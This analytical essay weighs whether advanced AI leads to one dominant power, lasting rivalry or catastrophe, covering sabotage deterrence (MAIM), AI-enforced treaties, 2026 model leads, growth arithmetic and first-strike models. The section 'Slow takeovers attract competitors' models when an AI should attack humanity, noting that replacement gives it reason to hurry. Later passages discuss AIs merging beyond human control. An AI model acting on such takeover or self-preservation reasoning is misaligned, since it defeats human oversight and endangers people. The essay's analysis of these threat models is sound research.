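The 25% comes from *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a LessWrong post. Its author expects advanced AI to shift military power too quickly for the present balance to hold. A country with a big enough technological lead could disable other countries' forces, including their nuclear weapons, and suffer little retaliation. The author finds it implausible that several groups would each hold such an advantage at different times without any of them using it to entrench their power.

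The world would therefore settle into a stable state fairly soon. The author calls the result unipolar if one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future. It is multipolar if no nation has such an advantage through at least the end of the 21st century. It is an existential catastrophe if AI or anything else destroys humanity or takes away its power.

To get probabilities, the author guessed which outcome the leading AI project would try for and how often each kind of attempt would avoid catastrophe.

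| What the leading project attempts | Chance that it attempts this | Chance that the attempt avoids catastrophe | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar outcome | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 ≈ 17% |
| Multipolar outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 = 25% |

The rest is catastrophe:

1 − 1/6 − 1/4 = 7/12 ≈ 58%

Attempts at dominance account for 50 of those 58 percentage points. The author thinks these attempts are so dangerous because a rushed project would cut corners on safety and the winner might misuse its power. If humanity avoids catastrophe, these figures imply a 60% chance of a multipolar outcome and a 40% chance of a unipolar one.

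The inputs are round guesses, and the calculation assumes that an attempt at dominance ends in either dominance or catastrophe. But in one of the post's stories, other nuclear powers discover a state's secret superintelligence project and force that state to join a multinational one, so the failed attempt leads to a multipolar world. If one attempt in five failed this way and the others turned out as before, the chance of a multipolar outcome would rise to 38% and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 48%. The calculation also ignores the opposite case, in which states agree to stay level and one later breaks the agreement and achieves dominance.

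The definition of "multipolar" is unusually broad. In one story that qualifies, the nuclear powers move all frontier AI development into a single data center complex, inspect one another to prevent secret projects, and eventually build one superintelligence that tries to please all their governments. No state dominates, but there is only one advanced AI, so Bostrom would probably call this a singleton. In another story, a state wins the race outright and then chooses to share its power with everyone. That doesn't fit even the author's definition very well, because one nation did hold a decisive advantage.

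The definition is narrow in other ways. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* counts every world in which humans have lost power as a catastrophe, even if several AIs go on competing afterwards, so most of Christiano's and Critch's stories would fall within the 58%. It also matches the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* to a unipolar story, in which the leading state pacifies the others with token concessions, so the bargain between the two AIs in that ending doesn't count as a balance. The 25% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of the chance that real rivalry lasts.

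The post implies a minimum duration for the balance it describes. The author gives a 50% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2031 and expects the world to settle down soon after that, or even before. A balance that began at the end of 2031 would have to last 69 years to reach the end of the century.

The author expects temporary arrangements to be much shorter-lived. A worldwide moratorium or mutual threats of sabotage might hold for a while, but the author doesn't expect them to delay superintelligence by "more than a few decades". A nuclear war could set civilization back by decades or centuries, after which the survivors would probably face the same choice again. The "few decades" is a limit on the delay, so it isn't quite an estimate of how long the rivals would coexist, but it suggests that a balance that depends on nobody building superintelligence would end well before 2100.

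One commenter objected that the post seemed to assume AI would give some country a widely recognized decisive advantage before AI itself threatened everyone. The author answered that AI would most likely take over while nations were still trying to beat each other. A human-controlled victory would require a project with a large secret lead that had also solved alignment, which the author thought unlikely.

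### Threatening to sabotage the leader

The best-known proposal for keeping rival states in balance is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced it in *Superintelligence Strategy* and modeled it on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. Under MAIM, a state that aggressively tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

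Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American company is about to let its AI improve itself without limit. China might fear that within months it would be unable to defend itself. It could use a cyberattack to ruin the training run or, if that failed, bomb the data center. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. If both governments understand that the other would destroy any project meant to pull ahead, neither has much to gain from starting one, and they stay roughly level.

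Hendrycks and his coauthors thought this already described the position of the AI superpowers, since large data centers are relatively easy to sabotage. They recommended making the threats more predictable. States could tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see more of what goes on inside. They called the regime "potentially stable", which doesn't indicate how long it would last.

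Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, but MAIM has to prevent the dangerous AI from being built, because a state that already has a decisive advantage may have no reason to fear sabotage. Rivals therefore have to notice the project in time and be able to stop it.

*Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, compares MAIM with an earlier proposal for an international agreement whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data center. That proposal assumes that outsiders can monitor AI progress up to some level and interrupt it there, and that doing so prevents smarter-than-human AI. MAIM relies on much the same assumptions, so, like the treaty in *AI 2040*, it could fail if superintelligence needs few chips.

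States have hidden large weapons programs before. The *Geopolitical Singularity* post cites the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons program, which foreign inspectors first visited two years after a defector's revelations. The post suggests that a superintelligence project might need to mislead other governments for only a few months.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, warned that a race for superintelligence could lead within a decade to confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis. One reason they gave was that the rules are far less clear to states than they were with nuclear weapons. Because AI improves by degrees, while a missile launch is a definite event, two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a training run had gone too far, and one might attack a project the other considered routine.

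### Is cheating worth it?

*The Jackpot Jinx*, a LessWrong post, raises the more basic objection that MAIM doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no party can do better by changing only its own behavior. If holding back isn't an equilibrium, at least one state would gain by secretly going ahead, even when it expects the others to carry out their threats.

Some invented numbers show when this would happen. Let the present balance be worth 1 to a state, a sabotaged project 0, and world dominance *J*. If rivals stop a secret project with probability *q*, cheating is worthwhile when:

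(1 − *q*)*J* > 1

To deter attempts at dominance, rivals must stop at least 90% of them if dominance is worth 10 times as much as the present balance, and at least 99% if it is worth 100 times as much. As dominance becomes more valuable, fewer intelligence failures are enough to undermine deterrence.

But this treats a failed attempt as costing only the project and the benefits of the old balance. If a failed bid led to a war that the state valued at −10, cheating would be worthwhile only when:

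(1 − *q*)*J* − 10*q* > 1

With a jackpot of 100, rivals would then need to stop only 90% of attempts, so MAIM can be an equilibrium if failure is bad enough. But the same threat makes a mistaken attack far more destructive, and *The Jackpot Jinx* also warns that uncertainty about who would do what makes miscalculation more likely.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which examines a world without international coordination to prevent dangerous AI, suggests what would follow if deterrence failed. In that world, once AI has automated most of the work that limits AI research, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, so its advantage "can only grow" until it is decisive. That is too strong as a general rule, because rivals can steal the leader's model or attack its computers, as they do in *AI 2027*. But the leader's faster progress would make a lapse in deterrence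 hard to repair. A state that escaped sabotage for a few months would come out further ahead and better able to resist the next attempt, so a balance that had lasted for years might collapse within a few months.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered MAIM's critics by arguing that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. In their view, capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the sensible course is to turn those threats into a more stable form of deterrence. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes states will leave one another's projects alone, but a weaker one to the charge that the balance would be brief, since the best available option could still fail within a few years.

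*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a proposal on the EA Forum, extends MAIM to several sovereign states and draws on earlier plans for centralized international control of AI. With more states watching, a project would be harder to hide, but more governments could also attack by mistake, so it isn't obvious that a larger group would keep the peace for longer.

Even a fairly reliable balance would have trouble lasting until 2100. The table shows the chance that a balance would survive the 69 years from the end of 2031, assuming the same chance of a breakdown every year.

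| Chance of breakdown each year | Chance of lasting 69 years |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 71% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 3% | 12% |
| 5% | 3% |

If the balance had a 5% chance of failing each year, it would have an even chance of lasting about 14 years. That might be long enough, because in the *Geopolitical Singularity* scenario that uses MAIM, the threats only have to keep the rivals level until the states agree on a treaty, which AI then enforces.

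### Treaties that AI enforces

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an AI-enforced treaty could last almost indefinitely. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They do not predict that anyone will build such institutions.

Past attempts at permanence have failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire about a century. Finnveden and his coauthors traced such failures to foreign invasion, the death of leaders, new technologies that favor new values, and rebellion. They thought AGI could remove or greatly weaken each cause. For example, an AI needn't age, and an army of loyal AIs wouldn't join a coup.

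Finnveden and colleagues suggested that rival states could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, much as the AIs do in *AI 2027*, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. Neither state would have to trust the other's future leaders. Their proposal goes further than the treaties Bostrom discussed, because it explains how the enforcer could stay the same long after its builders had died.

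The AIs would first need an exact record of what they were supposed to enforce. A written treaty can't anticipate every dispute, so the states could store whole AI minds that had studied the agreement and discussed difficult cases with the people who made it. When a new problem came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of one of these minds and ask for a ruling.

Digital copying can keep that record intact. Suppose there are three copies of each piece of information, and each has a 1% chance of damage before the next check. If a computer restores whatever most of the copies agree on, it gets the wrong answer at most 0.03% of the time. With five copies the figure is about 0.001%. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would have to spread its copies around the world to prevent one disaster from destroying them all.

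The harder problem is that an AI might change its goals as it learns, even if nothing damages its memory. Finnveden and colleagues proposed often resetting AIs to a thoroughly tested version. If a job required long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the AI doing it. Several copies could also review the same evidence in different orders and vote on the answer. A very cautious institution could refuse to consider any argument that seemed to change its AIs' values, or even stop technological progress.

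All of this depends on solving the alignment problem, though perhaps an easier version of it. The AIs would need only roughly human-level ability, and the institution could use slow, expensive safety methods because it could stop anyone else from building a less careful competitor. If people don't solve alignment in time, the paper predicts that misaligned AI will end up ruling the world.

The institution would also need overwhelming power. The claim about millions of years assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and let it defend itself. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival institution, or settling parts of space beyond its control. Finnveden and colleagues were especially confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by standing still. They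 were less sure about trillions of years, mainly because it might meet aliens.

States wouldn't have to commit to anything so long at the start. They could set up an arrangement for a few decades, then extend it as the technology improved and they became surer of what they wanted. Their leaders might also have a selfish reason to begin early. If AI speeds up wars and shifts in power as much as it speeds up thinking, a person could live through a lot of upheaval in one year. So even leaders who only wanted to stay safe and in office for the rest of their lives might need a far more stable world than today's.

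Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists AGI-enforced institutions among several developments that could have extremely lasting effects. Its author considers these developments fairly likely within our lifetimes, but is not very confident that they will happen.

Under such a treaty, each state might keep its government, its territory and its share of space for a million years. The *Geopolitical Singularity* post would count that as multipolar because no nation could dominate another, but by Bostrom's definition the multipolar period would end when the enforcer took over.

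*AGI and Lock-in* also mentions a way that division could become permanent without anyone enforcing it. If many independent groups set out to settle space in different directions, they might eventually be too far apart for anyone to coordinate them again.

### Prediction markets and polls

Forecasting sites have posted large questions about singletons, but few forecasters have answered them. Metaculus' "Will transformative AI result in a singleton (as opposed to a multipolar world)?" is the closest to the subject. It opened in November 2023, closes to new forecasts in 2035, and is scheduled to resolve on January 1, 2050.

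| Question | Date of figure | Forecasters | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: singleton or multipolar world | February 2025 | 54 | 50% |
| Metaculus: the same question | November 2025 | 59 | 33% |
| Metaculus: one company dominates the economy | July 2025 | 58 | 3% |
| Manifold: only one superintelligence for long enough | 2023 or later | 18 | 64% |

In February 2025 the Metaculus forecast was 50%, but forecasters disagreed widely, with the middle half of their forecasts running from 17% to 74%. The fall to 33% looks like a sizable shift towards expecting a multipolar world, but with so few forecasters, a handful of people could have caused it.

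The 33% is fairly close to the 40% that the *Geopolitical Singularity* figures give for a unipolar outcome if humanity avoids catastrophe. But the two are less comparable than they look, because a superintelligence shared by all the nuclear powers would be multipolar in the post and could easily count as a singleton on Metaculus. The other 67% is only the chance that AI leads to a multipolar world, whether that world lasts 20 years or 2,000.

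The 3% comes from a much narrower question, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024). The middle half of forecasts ran from 1% to 14%. A forecaster could give 3% here and 33% to a singleton without contradiction, because a government or a treaty could also form a singleton, and could do so more than five years after AGI.

The 64% comes from *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, a market on Manifold, where people bet with play money. The question is whether there will be "only one superintelligence rather than multiple" for long enough that it becomes "more powerful than any single government". The market closes in 2300. A commenter describes ChatGPT as less than 20 weeks old, so the discussion dates from about April 2023.

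Traders are betting on whether the first superintelligence will become stronger than any one government before anyone creates a second. If two superintelligences appeared a week apart and merged a month later, the answer would be no, even though their rivalry ended almost at once. If the first became stronger than the United States but was still weaker than the United States and China together, the answer would be yes, even though a second could then arrive and compete with it for centuries. The market therefore measures whether rivalry between superintelligences begins early, and gives very little information about when it would end.

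The question came from Jacy Reese Anthis, a social scientist who studies AI. In *My Answers to the Big Questions* (Anthis, 2021), he keeps a public list of beliefs with a probability for each. He raised his probability for this belief from 65% to 70% in February 2023 and to 75% in November 2024, both times because he had come to expect AGI sooner. It was still 75% when he updated the list in March 2026. Anthis didn't explain the connection, and an earlier date doesn't by itself give the leader a longer head start.

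## What decides how fast rivals are overtaken or merge?

Whether a leader can overpower or outgrow its rivals depends largely on how far ahead it is and how much it can grow before the next competitor reaches the same point. These factors probably matter more to the rivalry than when AGI arrives. Whether rivals would merge depends more on how well AIs can keep promises to one another.

### The arithmetic of a lead

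Suppose two rivals follow the same path of growth, with the follower *L* months behind. The leader's size relative to the follower's is then simply how much the leader grew in the last *L* months. If both double every *d* months:

Ratio = 2^(*L*/*d*)

A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as big as its rival if both double every 12 months, four times if every three months, and 64 times if every month.

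Whichever ratio applies, it stays the same for as long as the doubling time does, even if growth is very fast. A leader that is four times as strong today will still be four times as strong in ten years, when both rivals are far bigger. A 64-fold advantage might be enough to win at once, but a leader that doesn't win at once won't increase its advantage by waiting.

Accelerating growth doesn't. Suppose the leader's size is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the current date and *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The follower is on the same curve but reaches infinity *L* months later, so:

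Ratio = (*T* + *L* − *t*)/(*T* − *t*)

With a six-month lead, the ratio is only 1.1 five years before *T*. It reaches 2 when *T* is six months away and 11 when *T* is 18 days away. Two powers could look evenly matched for years and then become very unequal within weeks, even though the lead stayed at six months throughout. Bostrom's example of a one-year takeoff works in much the same way.

Physical limits eventually slow the leader down. If nobody interferes, a follower that is *L* months behind reaches the same limits *L* months later, and the two are level again. A leader with a six-month head start therefore has roughly six months to use its advantage, after which the rivalry could continue indefinitely.

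The ratio is also the number of equally strong followers that would have to join forces to match the leader. Two would be more than enough at a ratio of 1.4, but at 64 there may not be enough rivals in the world. In the 17th and 18th centuries, European states repeatedly formed coalitions against the strongest among them. A group of AI powers could do the same in a close race if it organized before the gap became too wide.

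### Leads that shrink as progress speeds up

Both formulas assume that the lead stays the same length, but it may change. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even if AI transformed the economy over several years. He thought a country with a 30-year technological lead could probably have conquered its competitors at any time since the Industrial Revolution. If progress ran 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads that long are fairly common.

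*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws part of its author's earlier argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 36 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers one a month, the project is three years ahead. If the rival starts discovering ten a month, the same 36 ideas are a lead of less than four months.

Kokotajlo compared the rivals to two identical cars joining a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration came from a strong wind behind both cars, the gap in time would shrink. The wind represents discoveries that anyone can use, so a project that does only a small share of the world's research will tend to lose its lead as progress speeds up.

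A very large project might still take over. Kokotajlo thought a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead to do so. A reader added that spying and leaks may not speed up as much as research does, which would make secrets easier to keep than in the past. Kokotajlo agreed, but wasn't sure this would offset the shrinking lead.

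### Leads in 2026

The leads between top AI companies are much shorter than those in Kokotajlo's range. GPT-4 was the most capable model for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, but the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The median model kept it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at just over three months.

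The gap between countries is longer. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capabilities index, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in an evaluation that April.

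Three months later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this lead might have disappeared. The Chinese company Moonshot had announced Kimi K3, which placed above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a widely used ranking of text models. But the gap between Chinese and US models varied by test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber capabilities. The cyber result matters more than a ranking of written answers for a power that wants to disable a rival.

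By late November, there were concerns that Chinese companies could fall as much as nine months behind because of chip controls and a crackdown on copying from American models (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

Anybody can download open-weight models, so any government or company with enough chips need be no further behind the leaders than open models are behind closed ones. Epoch AI put this gap at four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which suggests that public tests make open models look better than they are. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

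The table puts these leads into the formula for steady growth.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (median time at the top) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 4 months (open and closed models) | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months (China and the United States) | 1.5 | 3.4 | 128 |

A company would need extraordinarily fast growth to get far ahead of its nearest competitor. The United States could get far ahead of China with slower growth, and seven months is within Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years. The real gaps may also be longer, because most of these comparisons use released models, and companies can keep better ones private.

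### How fast can AI improve AI?

The doubling time is much less certain than the lead. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* says that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months, and the table's middle column uses that figure. But nobody has measured a doubling time for power itself, and an AI that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good at winning a war or running an economy.

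Training is one limit on how fast a leader can pull away. Even an AI that thinks of improvements very quickly has to train a successor to benefit from most of them, which commonly takes three to six months. A country with a seven-month lead could train one or two new generations before its rival caught up to where the country began, but a company with a seven-week lead couldn't finish one. New chips, data centers and power plants take months or years to build, which slows the cycle further.

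AI might get past this limit, because developers can improve the software around a model without retraining it, and future systems may learn continuously as they work. But research may become harder as the easy improvements run out, in which case growth would slow and followers would catch up.

The share of AI research that AI does is a rough guide to how much it is speeding things up. If people do as much research as before and AI adds the rest, a share of *s* makes research 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast:

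| AI's share of research | Speed of research compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

But this requires the AI's share of progress, and a company can more easily count the tasks its AI led or the code it wrote. An AI could write 90% of the code, but if its experiments still had to wait for the same scarce chips, research would go much less than ten times as fast. Even a good measurement of today's speedup wouldn't show whether growth will accelerate as in the second formula. That depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and the record of AI doing AI research is still too short to tell.

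### Copying the leader

A follower can build on a leader's work instead of discovering everything for itself. One common shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (LessWrong, 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide China's AI capabilities into those it develops with its own chips, talent and data, and those it gets from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage.

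They argued that people should ask what the gap with China would be if American companies slowed down. If China depends mostly on copying, it would slow down too and the American lead would survive, but if its progress is mostly homegrown, it would catch up. The size of the gap today therefore may not predict how long the lead would last during a pause.

Copying also limits how far a leader can get ahead. If a rival can obtain each new model within six months, it will never be much more than six months behind. But if every power doubles in strength each month, a six-month lag is still a 64-fold difference, so copying protects a weaker power much less when progress is very fast.

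Stealing might also become harder. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* pointed out that once AIs replace human researchers, hardly any people would know the secrets, and a human spy couldn't get a job among the AIs. The commenter thought even a small nation with a big enough head start ("Years definitely, months maybe") could then outgrow everyone else if the others didn't attack or blockade it.

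This seems too confident about security, since spies could still copy the model itself, as they do in *AI 2027*.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might win without attacking anybody if its economy became so large that the others no longer mattered. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility and argues that if AI can do all the work, more output buys more AI workers, which produce still more output, so growth may accelerate.

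Forethought's illustration uses this equation for each country's output:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the country's starting output and *k* sets the speed. The curve accelerates as before, but an economy that starts bigger reaches infinity sooner. Suppose one country begins with 60% of world output and the rest of the world, acting as one economy, has 40%.

| Time elapsed, as a share of the time until the leader's curve reaches infinity | Leader's share of world output |
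|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 99% | 98% |

For most of the period the change would be easy to miss.

The same equation works against a country that starts with less than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter. If all other countries traded freely among themselves, they would form the bigger economy and outgrow the United States. Forethought judged that an American lead in AI could plausibly push the US share above 50%. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

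No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on a supply chain that runs through many countries. Forethought imagined that an abrupt end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. A country with more than half the world's economy would still be ahead of its rivals, and if its output then doubled every few weeks, it would soon recover its losses. It could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

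Forethought saw copying by other countries as the strongest objection. American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might show German workers how to turn their machines into a robot factory, whose robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid very profitable sales, leaving the country poorer but with a larger share of the world economy. Forethought thought this would take a large, well-coordinated effort. It considered the most likely version to be an American-led bloc that extended today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian states, though a small group that had seized power might also try it.

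Like the people planning to seize power in Bostrom's example, members of such a bloc might worry that some partners would later shut them out too. Forethought suggested that a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this fear, and that a single country would have less to fear because its government could stop a breakaway group.

Growth doesn't have to accelerate if one side simply grows faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster than democracies, because they can reinvest more of their output or ignore environmental rules. How long it would take to outgrow the others depends on the difference between the growth rates:

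Time = log₂(final ratio ÷ starting ratio) ÷ (1/*d*₁ − 1/*d*₂)

In this formula, *d*₁ is the leader's doubling time and *d*₂ is everyone else's. For the leader to go from 60% of world output to 99%, the ratio of its output to everyone else's must rise from 1.5 to 99, which takes about six doublings.

| Leader doubles every | Others double every | Time from 60% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13 months | 79 years |
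| 12 months | 24 months | 12 years |
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 years |
| 1 month | 2 months | 1 year |

The first row shows roughly what would happen if the leader reinvested 39% of its output and otherwise similar rivals reinvested 36%. An advantage that small would take most of a century to end the rivalry. The last row assumes growth about as fast as Hanson expected in his em era, and the rivalry still lasts another year.

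Forethought also considered a single company that had a monopoly on the best AI and had acquired $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while everyone else had about $400 trillion. The company would need nine doublings to get ahead, since 2^9 is 512. To do this in nine months, it would have to double its capital every month. The author expected physical capital to take about a year to double just after AGI, so getting ahead would take about nine years even if everyone else's capital didn't grow. According to a later note in the article, the nine-month version is more plausible because the company's AI might already be far beyond AGI when it began building. The government would also have to allow the company's expansion.

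A temporary economic lead could become permanent in space. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country had 90% of the world's economy when it became possible to capture the rest of the Sun's energy, it might claim 90% of that energy, and others couldn't catch up later by copying its technology. It is unclear whether it could claim much more than its share of the economy. Either way, a leader that expected its rivals to catch up would have a strong reason to reach space first.

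### Attacking first

A leader doesn't need to outgrow its rivals if it can disable them. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modeled a contest between the first two AGIs that seek power. The first needs time *A* to prepare and carry out an attack. The second lags behind by *L* and needs time *D* to prepare a defense. The attack succeeds if:

*A* < *L* + *D*

The length of takeoff doesn't matter in this model, because it is the same for both AGIs and cancels out.

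Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein considered someone who expects the lag to be months, and attack and defense to take days each. They added up the probabilities of the cases in which either the lag or the defense takes longer than the attack, and got at least a 92% chance of a single winner. They also tried average values, in arbitrary units of time, with a defense time of 3 in both cases. With a lag of 60 and an attack time of 6, a single winner was almost certain. With a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, the chance was about 0.3%.

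The inequality also implies how long the two AGIs would coexist. The second completes its takeoff *L* after the first, and the attack comes *A* after the first's takeoff, so they coexist for *A* − *L*. If the attack succeeds, this is always less than *D*. For example, if the lag is 15 days, the attack takes 30 days and the defense takes 20 days, they coexist for 15 days before the first AGI wins. If the defense is ready in time, the rivalry never ends in the model, because a completed defense works against all later attacks.

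The 2026 measurements give a rough value for *L* but none for *A* or *D*. If the lag between the United States and China is seven months, any attack that takes less than seven months succeeds, even if the defense is instantaneous. A company with a seven-week lead would have to act much faster. It might have time for a cyberattack that deleted a competitor's models or secretly added faults to its code. Buying most of the world's chips or gaining enough political influence to ban its competitors would probably take too long.

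The model puts the defender at a disadvantage by assuming it can't begin preparing until its own AGI has finished takeoff. Real companies and governments already have security teams and weaker AI. According to The Decoder's article on Kimi K3, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to fend off an attack, though it took real effort. A nuclear power can also retaliate without AGI.

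AI could help cyberattackers more than defenders, or the reverse. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cited research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides spend little, but that defenders may gain it as both spend more. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random. The defender has only a 1% chance of fixing the flaw that the attacker found. If both sides find all 100, the defender can fix them all and leave the attacker nothing to use. Cheap, thorough AI searches could therefore protect weaker powers, provided those powers can search before the leader attacks.

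In a fuller version of the model, the leader weighs the value of winning against the penalty for failing, as a state tempted to cheat under MAIM would. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expected an attack unless that penalty was substantial.

They also found that an AGI is more likely to defend itself if it has many rivals or isn't sure that it is ahead. Even with a 92% chance of beating each of five rivals, an AGI would have only a 66% chance of beating all five if the contests were independent. When the best public model changes every seven weeks, no developer can be very sure of its position. Both points suggest that the close race of 2026 would favor a longer rivalry if it continued until AGI.

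### Slow takeovers attract competitors

An AI that needs years to prepare a takeover risks other AIs with incompatible goals appearing in the meantime. Suppose its chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, and that after defeating humanity it would have to fight every other AI on equal terms. If the number of AIs grows by 20% a year, starting from one, it should wait. After about six and a half years, it is certain to defeat humanity, and with about three AIs in existence, it has a 30% chance of defeating the others too.

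If the number of AIs triples every year instead, the AI's overall chance of success falls from the first day, so its best choice is to attack immediately, with a 1% chance of success. An AI whose developers are about to replace it has even more reason to hurry. This could lead to a series of early, failed attacks that alert people to the danger. The AIs might also gang up on whichever came closest to winning, or report one another to humans in exchange for trust.

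This makes a long, quiet preparation by a single AI less likely than many takeover stories suggest. The rivalry could still last a very long time, since competitors can keep pulling down whichever AI is ahead. The argument also depends on the AIs having goals that leave no room for compromise. If they can make reliable deals, they might avoid most of the fighting.

### Merging

Wei Dai has long argued that AIs could make a more complete deal than humans can. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging reduces these problems but makes it harder to stop managers and employees from pursuing their own interests. Two AIs could merge by building a third that pursued a combination of their goals. If the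 third AI had no interests of its own, they would avoid most of the usual problem with merging.

The simplest combination is a weighted sum, where *U*₁ and *U*₂ measure how well an outcome satisfies each AI:

Combined goal = *wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂

Suppose there are 100 units of resources on Earth and 100 in space. The first AI values each unit on Earth at 3 and each unit in space at 1, and the second has the opposite preferences. If they split the resources in both places evenly, each gets a value of 200. A merged AI that weighted their goals equally would use Earth for the first AI's goal and space for the second's, so each would get 300. Trade could achieve the same result, but only if each could rely on the other to keep the bargain for as long as both existed.

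In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai pointed out that merged AIs would not need laws to keep peace among themselves, so they might not keep the laws that Hanson hoped would also protect human property. Dai also thought an AI that people can shut down or change would have trouble merging with one that people can't. If he is right, human control would tend to keep rival AIs separate, but would also put the controlled AIs at a disadvantage against any that were free to merge.

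In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai described another route that, like Bostrom's superorganisms, depends on AI removing the coordination costs that limit human organizations. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might need to deal with one another, while 1,000 form almost 500,000. Dai thought a country might put its whole economy under copies of one loyal AI and outcompete countries that didn't. Other countries could do the same, so the likely result would be a few very large blocs unless one country had much better AI.

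Neither of Dai's 2019 posts estimates when AIs would merge or how long merging would take. Today's AI systems can't merge in the sense he meant, and a language model has no explicit goal that somebody could combine with another's. The ability to cooperate will probably improve gradually, so AIs might form partial alliances and shared institutions long before they could become a single agent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assumed that AGIs would not bargain. They borrowed two reasons from the political scientist James Fearon, who studied why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. Each side may exaggerate its strength, and neither can trust the other to keep the deal later.

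The second problem gets worse when growth accelerates. Suppose two AIs are dividing resources worth 100, and each would lose 5 in a war, whoever won. The stronger one has a 60% chance of winning today, so the weaker one can expect 40 − 5 = 35 from fighting. In six months the stronger one will have a 90% chance of winning. It could then expect 85 from a war, so it would leave the weaker one no more than 15. The weaker AI should fight now unless something guarantees it at least 35 later.

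A jointly built enforcer, as in *AI 2027*, would provide that guarantee if the two rivals could finish it before the balance of power shifted. Very fast growth therefore gives rivals a stronger reason to merge but less time to do it safely. If they need most of a year to replace their chips, as in the 2026 scenario, a merger might take too long in a world where power doubles every month.

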